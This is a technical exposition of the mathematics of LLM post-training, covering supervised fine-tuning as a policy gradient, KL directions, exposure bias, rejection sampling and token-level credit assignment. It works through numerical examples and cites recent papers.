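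$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as a policy gradient on fixed data with every advantage set to 1, so a careless demonstration is weighted as heavily as an excellent one.

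For a single prompt, the loss splits into two sums:

$$-\sum_y p_{\text{demo}} \log \pi_\theta = -\sum_y p_{\text{demo}} \log p_{\text{demo}} \;+\; \sum_y p_{\text{demo}} \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

The sum without $\pi_\theta$ measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are, and training can't change it. The other sum is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{demo}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the loss is lowest when the model copies the demonstrators exactly.

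Suppose the earlier model, which chooses between a good option a and a bad option b, is trained on demonstrations that choose a 70% of the time. If $p$ is the model's probability of choosing a, the derivative of the SFT loss with respect to the logit is $p - 0.7$, so training stops at $p = 0.7$. The gradient of the expected reward there is still $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so reinforcement learning would keep raising $p$ towards 1. With a KL penalty relative to the SFT model, the optimal $p$ is 86% for $\beta = 1$ and over 99.99% for $\beta = 0.1$.

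An imperfect copy can't do much better than the demonstrators either. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that for any reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the copy's average reward falls short of the demonstrators' by at most the Hellinger distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions. Applying the inequality to $1 - r$ shows that the copy's average reward can't exceed the demonstrators' by more than that distance. If the demonstrators' responses are good 70% of the time, the responses of a copy at a distance of 0.05 would be good between 65% and 75% of the time.

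Sampling at a lower temperature can exceed this limit because it shifts the trained model's distribution toward whichever answers are already common. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that learned to give the good answer 70% of the time would give it 84% of the time. If only 30% of the demonstrations were good, the same temperature would reduce the share of good answers to 16%.

### Two directions of KL divergence

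The divergence in the SFT loss, often called forward KL, averages over what the demonstrators write. It becomes very large if the model gives a tiny probability to something they write often. Reverse KL, like the penalty in RLHF, averages over what the model writes.

The full RLHF objective is itself a reverse KL divergence in disguise. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy from the earlier formula, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the divergence gives, for one prompt,

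$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so maximising the RLHF objective means minimising the reverse divergence from $\pi^*$. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models that cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly, where the direction of the divergence matters most.

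Suppose a model must choose two tokens independently, so that the second choice can't depend on the first. Half the demonstrations are aa and half are bb. Both earn a reward of 1, while ab and ba earn 0. If the model writes a with probability $p$ in the first position and $q$ in the second, the SFT loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(pq) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big((1-p)(1-q)\big)$$

which is lowest at $p = q = 0.5$. The expected reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$.

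| Model | aa | ab or ba | bb | SFT loss | KL(model ‖ demonstrators) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token is a with probability 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.39 | infinite | 0.50 |
| Each token is a with probability 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 2.41 | infinite | 0.82 |
| Always aa | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 1.00 |

SFT produces a model that writes a worthless response half the time, because that is the only way to give both kinds of demonstration, aa and bb, a fair probability. A model that always writes aa earns the full reward, but its SFT loss is infinite because it gives bb zero probability. Never writing bb is a problem if people want variety, which this reward doesn't measure.

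The example is artificial in that a language model conditions its second token on its first, so it could pick a or b at random and then repeat it, which would give the lowest possible SFT loss and a reward of 1. The conflict appears only when the model can't represent what the demonstrators do. Rohatgi and colleagues mention two such situations, a model too small for the variety of text it has to learn and a weak student trained on a stronger teacher's output.

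### Errors on text the demonstrators never wrote

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. This method is called teacher forcing. When the trained model answers a question, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. The SFT loss gives no weight to partial texts that no demonstrator would write.

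*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) shows how much a small error rate per token can matter. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being one that no demonstrator would write, and the response never recovers from such an error. The divergence grows only in proportion to length, but the chance of an error-free response is $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ for 100 tokens and below 1% for 500.

The classical results come from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a task of $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, its expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. This is because the chance of making any mistake is at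 most $T\varepsilon$, and after a mistake all the remaining steps, up to $T$ of them, can go wrong. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10.

Their alternative, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, and adds those answers to the training data. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 3$ and the same numbers as before, the limit falls from 10 to 0.3.

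The quadratic bound needs several qualifications when applied to language models, though people often cite it as a law about them. It sums a loss over every step. When the whole response gets one score between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives a limit of $T\varepsilon$. The bound also describes the worst case, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that asking the expert for more labels doesn't help in the worst case.

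Even the growth with length may disappear. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. They assume that the model can represent the demonstrator exactly. For a demonstrator who always gives the same answer to the same prompt, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the shortfall in reward is at most

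$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses between. Length does not appear. If one set of weights handles every position, as in a transformer, $|\Pi|$ need not grow with length either. Their proof bounds the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the response, instead of adding up errors token by token. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, longer tasks did not widen the gap, and in simplified language experiments length made little difference.

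If we don't assume that the model can represent the demonstrator, error can again grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which a good model is available, but next-token training finds one whose squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrators grows in proportion to length. They also prove that no objective that adds up separate token losses can avoid this in general, even if the expert labels the learner's own text. Exposure bias is therefore a risk when the model can't fully match its demonstrators, and training on its own text with token-by-token labels may reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

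### A model that cannot delete

Swamy and colleagues object to applying the DAgger argument to text because a language model can't delete a token it has written, whereas a driver who drifts off course can steer back. A mistake the model can't recover from makes $u$ as large as $T$, so the linear bound $uT\varepsilon$ becomes $T^2\varepsilon$ again. To address this, Cundy and Ermon added a backspace action that removes the previous token. This action, combined with a training objective that penalises straying from the data more heavily, improved on ordinary next-token training in text generation and arithmetic.

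A language model can't delete what it has written, but it can correct an error in later text, for example by writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a model recovers from an error. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024, had answered correctly in several steps, replaced one step with an error, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on primary-school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On the primary-school mathematics, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

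*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some recovery in every model it tested, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, though all except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Both experiments used errors that the researchers inserted, which may be easier to notice than a model's own errors.

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-4B's own failed solutions to competition problems at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples they show, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but success then dropped sharply and stayed low. Later cuts also left fewer tokens before the length limit, so the drop doesn't measure recoverability alone. The model could still recover in some cases, since a short instruction in a new user message raised the success rate substantially.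 The same words inside the model's own response made almost no difference.

The objection weakens the linear bound, but there is still reason to train on the model's own text. Such training can make recovery more common where it is possible. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) deliberately trains for recovery by starting rollouts from the openings of failed responses. If the model can't recover, a score for the finished response can still teach it to avoid the token that led to failure.

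Demonstrations can also contain corrections, and imitating them may be enough to teach a model to correct its own errors. One of the models Jia and Mu studied carried fewer errors forward, which they credit to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek had made that model by supervised fine-tuning on R1's responses.

### Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

Goldberg (2023), building on a talk by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, gives a different argument against relying on SFT, based on factual questions. In one of Schulman's examples, reported by The Decoder, a demonstration pairs a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo with the answer "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to answer from what it has learned. If it didn't, it may memorise this one answer, which does little harm, or it may pick up the more general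 habit of making up a confident title when it hasn't learned the real one. The person writing the demonstration can't tell which will happen, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned.

Here too, the demonstrators do something the model can't represent. Suppose the model never learned the birthplaces of 100 people and can't tell these people apart. The demonstrations name London for 20 of them and a different city for each of the other 80. Unless the model memorises the answers, it minimises its SFT loss by saying London 20% of the time and each other city 1% of the time. It would be right about 5% of the time and would never say "I don't know", because no demonstrator did.

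Adding demonstrations of "I don't know" helps only if they match the gaps in the model's knowledge. Otherwise the model learns to withhold facts it has. Schulman proposes teaching the behaviour by demonstration and using reinforcement learning to teach when to use it.

Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", but several of its steps are empirical. The model has to generalise from the demonstrations instead of memorising them. It also needs some internal signal of whether it has learned an answer, or no training method could teach it when to abstain. Schulman thought models had such a signal, at least for simple questions. The model must also sometimes produce "I don't know" during training, or there will be no such responses to reward.

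The reward has to be right as well. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. A model whose best guess has probability $p$ of being right gains by answering when $p - (1-p)c > 0$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. With $c = 0$, as is usual when a program marks answers right or wrong, guessing is never worse than abstaining, so reinforcement learning would encourage the guessing it is meant to reduce. A reward model can have a similar fault because, as Schulman pointed out, labellers may lack the information to check a claim and may approve whatever sounds right.

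Goldberg concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning, but the argument supports this only under Goldberg's broad definition, which includes any method that scores the model's own answers. For example, a developer could ask the model each question several times, check the answers, and write "I don't know" demonstrations for the questions it keeps getting wrong. The final step would be ordinary SFT, but choosing the examples would require scoring the model's answers.

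### Negative feedback

Goldberg also argues that demonstrations give only positive feedback. In learning theory, a demonstrator can leave a learner with a false rule by withholding the examples that would disprove it. The learner can discover the error if it proposes its own answers and receives feedback when they are wrong.

SFT does lower the probability of other responses, since the probabilities must add up to one, but it doesn't distinguish good alternatives from bad ones. In the earlier example, the model gives "cat", "ball" and "car" probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. If the demonstration says "cat", the SFT update changes the three logits in proportion to +0.341, −0.242 and −0.099. Suppose "ball" would have been just as good and "car" makes no sense. SFT still lowers the logit for "ball" more than twice as much as the logit for "car", because "ball" was more likely. If the model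 samples "ball" and receives a high reward, reinforcement learning raises the logit for "ball".

Negative feedback helps only if the model produces the mistake during training and the scorer recognises it. Goldberg's theoretical version assumes a teacher who always tells the truth, whereas human labels are noisy. Negative feedback is also not exclusive to reinforcement learning, because direct preference optimisation trains on rejected responses too.

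### SFT on the model's own best responses

These arguments concern SFT on responses that didn't come from the current model. If developers instead sample responses from the current model, keep those with a high score and run SFT on them, the reward rises. In the simplest case, this procedure is equivalent to the score-function estimator.

Draw $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a prompt and give each a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. Discard the failures, add up the SFT gradients of the rest and divide by $N$:

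$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\, r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The two sides are equal because multiplying a term by 0 or 1 is the same as discarding or keeping it. The right-hand side is the score-function estimate without a baseline, and the equality holds for every batch, not only on average.

Ordinary SFT code would divide by the number of responses kept instead of $N$. This divides the gradient by roughly the success rate, so for large batches the result approaches $\nabla_\theta J / J$, the gradient of $\log J$. In the two-option model with $p = 0.2$, it is $0.16/0.2 = 0.8$. For one prompt this changes only the step size, but across many prompts it gives more weight to those the model rarely solves.

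The filter is essential because without it every response has a weight of 1, and the average gradient is zero by the proof about baselines. Swamy and colleagues use this fact to show that a simplified version of SPIN, a method that contrasts demonstrations with the model's own unscored responses, has the same average gradient as plain SFT.

Scoring only the demonstrations, and not the model's own samples, can also fall short. In the 70% example, removing the bad demonstrations would be enough, because a model that copied the rest would always give good responses. But in the two-token example, every demonstration already has a reward of 1, so filtering removes nothing and SFT still ends at an expected reward of 0.5.

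Suppose the 50/50 model now writes its own responses. Half are ab or ba, and the filter removes them. Suppose that by chance it keeps five aa and three bb. SFT on these eight makes each token a with probability 0.625, which raises the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.53. Fresh samples from the new model contain more aa than bb, and the filter increases the imbalance. If every later batch is large enough to match its average, the reward over the next three rounds is 0.61, 0.80 and 0.97. The chance imbalance was necessary because the average gradient at exactly 50/50 is zero for both filtered SFT and REINFORCE.

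When developers sample several responses to each prompt and fine-tune on the best, they usually call it rejection sampling. Repeating the process with the improved model is expert iteration. Le Roux and colleagues place STaR, ReST and ReST-EM in this family.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses STaR on a task where the model multiplies a list of random +1s and −1s. The model has learned from a mixture of bare answers and step-by-step solutions, and a bare answer is right about half the time. The paper proves that the first round of STaR is equivalent to next-token prediction on the same mixture with different proportions. Suppose 20% of responses are step-by-step and always right. STaR discards responses with wrong answers, so it keeps all of those and half of the other 80%, and the step-by-step share rises to a third. By the same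 arithmetic, the share would be a half after the second round and two thirds after the third. SFT on the original mixture would have kept it at 20%.

The identity is exact only for 0/1 rewards and fresh samples. After one update, the stored responses come from an older model, and further SFT on them trains the new model to reproduce the older model's successes. Le Roux and colleagues point out that this keeps the new model close to the old one and limits progress until developers sample again. Discarding failures also wastes the computation that produced them, especially on hard problems where successes are rare. With fresh samples, a baseline would use the failures by giving them a negative weight. With graded scores, training on every response above a threshold raises the chance of passing the threshold, which may differ from raising the average score.

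These differences affect speed and stability, and they can justify a more elaborate algorithm. But SFT on fixed demonstrations lacks scored samples from the model itself, and developers can add these while keeping the SFT loss.

Training on scored samples is also limited, because it can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in 1,000 sets of eight samples will include a success, whichever algorithm is used. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that training on outside text can introduce behaviour the model would not yet reliably produce, which is one reason to begin with demonstrations.

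## The mathematics of credit when one reward covers a whole response

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the credit assignment problem in 1961. A chess program's only feedback is whether it won or lost, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". To improve, the program has to work out which of those decisions deserve credit.

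*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this temporal problem from the structural one of dividing credit among a network's weights. In a language model, backpropagation handles the structural problem by computing how to change each weight, given how much more likely a token should become. The temporal problem of determining which tokens should become more likely remains.

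Richard Sutton wrote his 1984 doctoral thesis on temporal credit assignment, and in 1988 he published a method called temporal-difference learning. Suppose a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A learner that relies on outcomes has to wait until Saturday to correct Monday's forecast, but a temporal-difference learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast arrives. The same idea can be used to judge a decision by whether it raises the predicted outcome.

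Later papers mostly restated Minsky's question, and Pignatelli and colleagues found no agreed mathematical definition of credit. For language models, the policy gradient gives a definition that is good enough for training.

### The same number for every token

Reinforcement learning often discounts delayed rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 1,000 steps before the end would receive about 0.00004 of the reward. Developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 for language models, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), so every token receives the full reward $R$. With a baseline $b$, the score-function estimator therefore multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, $R - b$.

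Leave-one-out methods compute this number slightly differently from GRPO because they exclude a response's own reward from the group average. Both then apply the result uniformly to all tokens, as Lafuente-Mercado (2026) points out in *ARCA*. If a 300-token response earns 1 and the baseline is 0.4, all 300 tokens get a weight of 0.6, including any that made success less likely.

A small example shows what this costs. A response has 100 tokens, each either 0 or 1. The model picks each one independently with probability 0.5, and each has its own logit $z_t$, currently zero. The reward equals the first token, so the other 99 are irrelevant. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is $y_t - 0.5$. With a baseline of 0.5, the gradient estimate for token $t$ is

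$$(y_1 - 0.5)(y_t - 0.5)$$

For the first token this is $(\pm 0.5)^2$, so the estimate is 0.25 for every response. That is the true gradient, because the expected reward is $\sigma(z_1)$ and its derivative is $0.5 \times 0.5$. For each of the other tokens, the estimate is +0.25 or −0.25 at random. These estimates average to zero, which is the true gradient, because an irrelevant token is as likely to be a 1 in a good response as in a bad one.

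The squared signal is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The squared noise summed over 99 tokens is $99 \times 0.0625 \approx 6.19$. Averaging over $N$ responses divides the squared noise by $N$, so it equals the squared signal when $N = 99$.

| Credit given to tokens | Estimate for the first token | Estimate for each other token | Squared noise ÷ squared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, no baseline | 0 or 0.5 | −0.5, 0 or 0.5 | 199 |
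| Equal, baseline 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 or 0.25 | 99 |
| True advantages | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The true advantage of the first token is $\pm 0.5$, and that of every other token is zero. Using these values removes all the noise in this example. Equal credit is correct on average but adds noise, so training needs more rollouts.

With separate logits, the noise doesn't slow the rise in reward, because it only changes logits that don't affect the reward. But a real model uses the same weights for every token. Suppose a single logit sets the probability of a 1 at all 100 positions. The true gradient is still 0.25, but the estimate is now 0.25 plus 99 random terms of $\pm 0.25$, so its standard deviation is about 2.5. An update from one response moves the logit in the wrong direction 42% of the time and leaves it unchanged 8% of the time.

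In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) estimates that the total variance grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The example fits this estimate, but every token in the example is a coin toss. For a two-way choice with probability $p$, the average squared derivative of the log-probability is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. If the 99 irrelevant tokens were each 99% certain, the ratio of squared noise to squared signal would fall from 99 to about 4.

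Equal credit may work as well as it does because the tokens outside the critical decisions are nearly certain. Zhang attributes its reasonable results in single-response reasoning to the small number of critical decisions, but the 100-token example has only one and is still very noisy.

### Value and advantage

The advantage of a token is how much the value, the expected final reward given the text so far, changes when the model writes it:

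$$A_t = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Textbooks usually define the advantage as $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In text generation the two definitions agree, because adding the token fully determines the next state.

Two steps turn the equal-credit gradient into one with advantages. First, hold the text up to and including token $t$ fixed and average over everything that could follow. The gradient of the token's log-probability doesn't depend on what follows, so the reward can be replaced by its average:

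$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(x, y_{\le t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Second, subtract $V(x, y_{<t})$. It depends only on text written before token $t$, so it is a valid baseline at that position and leaves the average unchanged. Adding up the positions gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

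The advantages of a response also add up to $R - V(x)$, its reward minus the average reward for the prompt. Every value except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel in the sum.

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 6?" correctly 60% of the time. On one attempt, it writes a three-step solution and gets the wrong answer.

| Text added | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Equal credit |
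|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| = 60 + 42 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.60 |
| = 112 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.60 |

Equal credit penalises the opening step as much as the addition error, even though 90% of solutions that begin this way succeed. Across many such solutions, the opening step receives +0.4 when the solution succeeds and −0.6 when it fails. These average to +0.3, which is the step's advantage.

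Even true advantages usually leave some noise, because the gradient estimate still depends on which token the model sampled. In the earlier two-option example, subtracting the average reward of 0.2 produced the true advantages, but the gradient estimate was still either 0.64 or 0.04. The larger difficulty is that developers don't know the true values and have to estimate them, for instance with a critic or by sampling more continuations. Errors in those value estimates can replace noise with bias.

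### One action or many

Theoretical papers often treat the whole response as a single action. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a prompt, picks one complete response and receives its reward. Researchers call this setup a contextual bandit, after slot machines, which pay out as soon as the player pulls the lever.

Treating a response as a single action gives the same gradient as treating it as a chain of hundreds of token choices, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the baseline depends only on the prompt, the two views also give the same gradient estimate for every sampled response. They differ only when training uses information about unfinished text, such as a value for each position or a score for each step, because a single action has no intermediate positions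 to attach these to.

The single-action view also shows that some failures have nothing to do with dividing credit. The same paper proves that REINFORCE can make the best response extremely unlikely while the average reward rises, even with exact gradients. For example, suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.1, a decent one has reward 0.9 and probability 0.7, and a poor one has reward 0 and probability 0.2. The gradient for each response's logit is its probability times its reward minus the average reward of 0.73, or 0.1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.027 for the best response and 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.73) = 0.119 for the decent one. The decent response has the larger gradient because it is more common. After one step of size 1, the average reward rises to 0.76, but the probability of the best response falls from 0.1 to 0.097.

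In the paper's worst case, this decline continues until the best response is exponentially rare, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this decline, but repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest policy does, for the algorithms the paper analyses. Perfect token-level credit would not help, because the gradient in this example is already exact.

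### Credit as a counterfactual

An advantage compares what the model wrote with what it might have written, so it depends on how the model would have continued as well as on the text of the response. Suppose a model can attempt a proof by induction, which succeeds 30% of the time, or by checking cases, which succeeds 50%. The token that begins the induction has a negative advantage. If the model later learns to complete inductions 90% of the time, the same token in the same position has a positive advantage.

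Credit also depends on the comparison. In the 100-token example, writing a 1 first is worth 0.5 compared with the model's average choice, and 1 compared with writing a 0. Zhang therefore defines credit as a contrast in which the alternative has to be stated:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{with } a) - R(\text{with } a') \;\big|\; \text{same state},\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action the model took, $q$ is the chosen distribution of alternatives, and $\rho$ covers everything that happens afterwards, including the policy that continues the text and the program that scores it. Two papers that use a different $q$ or $\rho$ define different quantities, even if both use the word credit.

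A token's advantage also depends on its position. Suppose the reward is 1 only if two independent tokens, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, are both 1. The value starts at 0.25, rises to 0.5 after the first 1 and reaches 1 after the second. The second token therefore gets an advantage of 0.5 and the first only 0.25, although both matter equally to the reward. This doesn't harm training, because the second token has a nonzero advantage only in the half of responses where the first is a 1, so the average gradient is 0.125 for both. But reading one response's advantages as an explanation of its success would wrongly suggest that the second token mattered twice as much.

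### When credit can be identified

Zhang states two propositions about when this contrast can be learned from data. The positive one concerns an experiment that restores the exact state before the decision, runs both the original action and an alternative drawn from $q$, and continues both under the same conditions. If both actions are possible in that state, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Reusing the same random numbers in both branches can change the noise in this estimate but not its expected value.

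The negative proposition says that logs of text, actions and rewards may not reveal even the sign of the credit. Suppose a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the recorded text is always the same, the agent's action always matches the hidden variable, and the reward is always 1. Two worlds could have produced this log:

| Hidden variable | Action taken | Reward received | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
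|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, always choosing action 1 would earn an average reward of 1, and always choosing action 0 would earn 0.5. In world B, these averages are swapped. Both worlds produce the same log, so we can't tell which world we are in, however much data we log.

The counterexample works because the action depends on something missing from the log, as could happen if an agent uses a memory or an image that nobody recorded. This is much less of a problem in ordinary text generation, because the next token is drawn at random and, given the prompt and the text so far, the draw is independent of any hidden fact about the task. Each token is in effect a small randomised experiment. Softmax also gives every token some chance of appearing, although top-$k$ and top-$p$ sampling exclude some.

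A long piece of text almost never occurs twice, so the log contains only one choice of what follows it. Comparing that choice with others requires returning to the same point and generating alternatives. Zhang cautions that feeding the same text back into a model may not restore its exact internal state, and recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much they vary. If an agent has sent an email or changed a database, restoring the text is not enough, because the environment has also changed.

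### Which redistributions are safe

Developers who want more frequent feedback can add rewards during the response, at the risk of changing which response is best. A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell describes a safe way to do it, called potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each unfinished text and zero to every finished response. Then give each token an extra reward equal to the change in $\Phi$:

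$$F_t = \Phi(x, y_{\le t}) - \Phi(x, y_{<t})$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the extra rewards for a complete response add up to $-\Phi(x)$. This sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so the ranking of responses and the best policy do not change. Conversely, if the extra rewards are not of this form, they change the best policy in at least one task.

When $\Phi$ is the value function $V$, the shaped reward of each token is its advantage. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a related result: the advantage function of any policy, even a weak one, can serve as a reward for individual steps without changing which policy is best. They also show that using the Q-function, the expected reward after each step, can change which policy is best. In their example, the policy that maximizes the Q-function rewards scores at least a third of a point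 below the true best policy.

Rewarding each phrase with the value of the text so far can favor padding over a correct answer. Suppose that after any filler phrase, a model still has a 90% chance of answering correctly, so the value is 0.9. Ten filler phrases followed by a wrong answer then receive a total reward of 9, while an immediate correct answer receives 1. If each phrase is instead rewarded with the change in value, filler after the first phrase receives nothing.

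Rewarding each correct step has a similar weakness when the answer depends on every step being right. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. Adding up step scores would give a solution with one fatal error almost the same total as a perfect one.

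Shaping may help a policy gradient less than this suggests. The rewards that follow token $t$ now add up to $R - \Phi(x, y_{<t})$, so when each token's gradient is multiplied by that total, $\Phi$ acts as a baseline for each position. In the 100-token example, using the value as $\Phi$ removes all the noise, because the reward is known after the first token. But if the reward equals the last token instead, the value stays at 0.5 until the end, all 100 tokens receive $\pm 0.5$, and the ratio of noise to signal is 99 again. Removing that noise requires multiplying each token's gradient by that token's advantage alone, which is correct only if the values are accurate.

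Many proposals for token-level credit don't follow the theorem. Lafuente-Mercado describes a common form that multiplies a response's advantage by a separate weight for each token, with the weights adding up to one. If these weights depend on something like how surprising each token was, the average gradient generally changes. In the 100-token example, a rule that gave the first token a weight of zero would stop all learning, even though the remaining weights still added up to one. Such rules may work well, but experiments are needed to show that they do.

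### Whether outcome rewards are harder to learn from

Equal credit requires more rollouts, but a better algorithm might learn more from the same outcome scores. Jia and colleagues asked how much information these scores contain compared with process rewards, which score each step. They start with a fixed set of recorded responses of $H$ steps. Each outcome score is the sum of unknown step rewards, and the learner has a list $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Their method picks the candidate whose sums best fit the recorded outcomes, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the completed data to any algorithm designed for process rewards.

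If a response's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, the totals from several responses give information about the individual steps. Suppose every solution starts with A or B, reaches the same midpoint and ends with C or D. If AC earns 0.5, AD earns 0.8 and BC earns 0.3, then BD must earn $0.3 + 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.6$, even if no one has sampled it. With 20 such stages and two options at each, there are about a million paths but only 40 step rewards to learn.

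For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated reward is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded responses. $C$ compares how often $\pi$ makes a given choice in a given situation with how often the data do, and takes the largest such ratio. If $C$ is moderate, the number of samples needed grows only as a power of the length. On this basis the authors suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice comes from the algorithms and not from the information in the scores.

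The result doesn't carry over easily to token-level text generation. It relies on different paths reaching the same intermediate state, but here the state is everything written so far, so once two texts differ, they never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing direct preference optimisation, that $C$ then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole responses. If the new policy makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely, that ratio is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. The guarantee is useful only if a shorter summary of the text, such as which equations a solution has established, is enough to determine what each later step is worth.

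"Process reward" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than most developers give it. When a program checks only the final answer, the theorem's step rewards are all zero until the last, which is the result, so recording them would add no information. A person who marks the step where a solution went wrong supplies new information, but the theorem's comparison doesn't include that kind of feedback.

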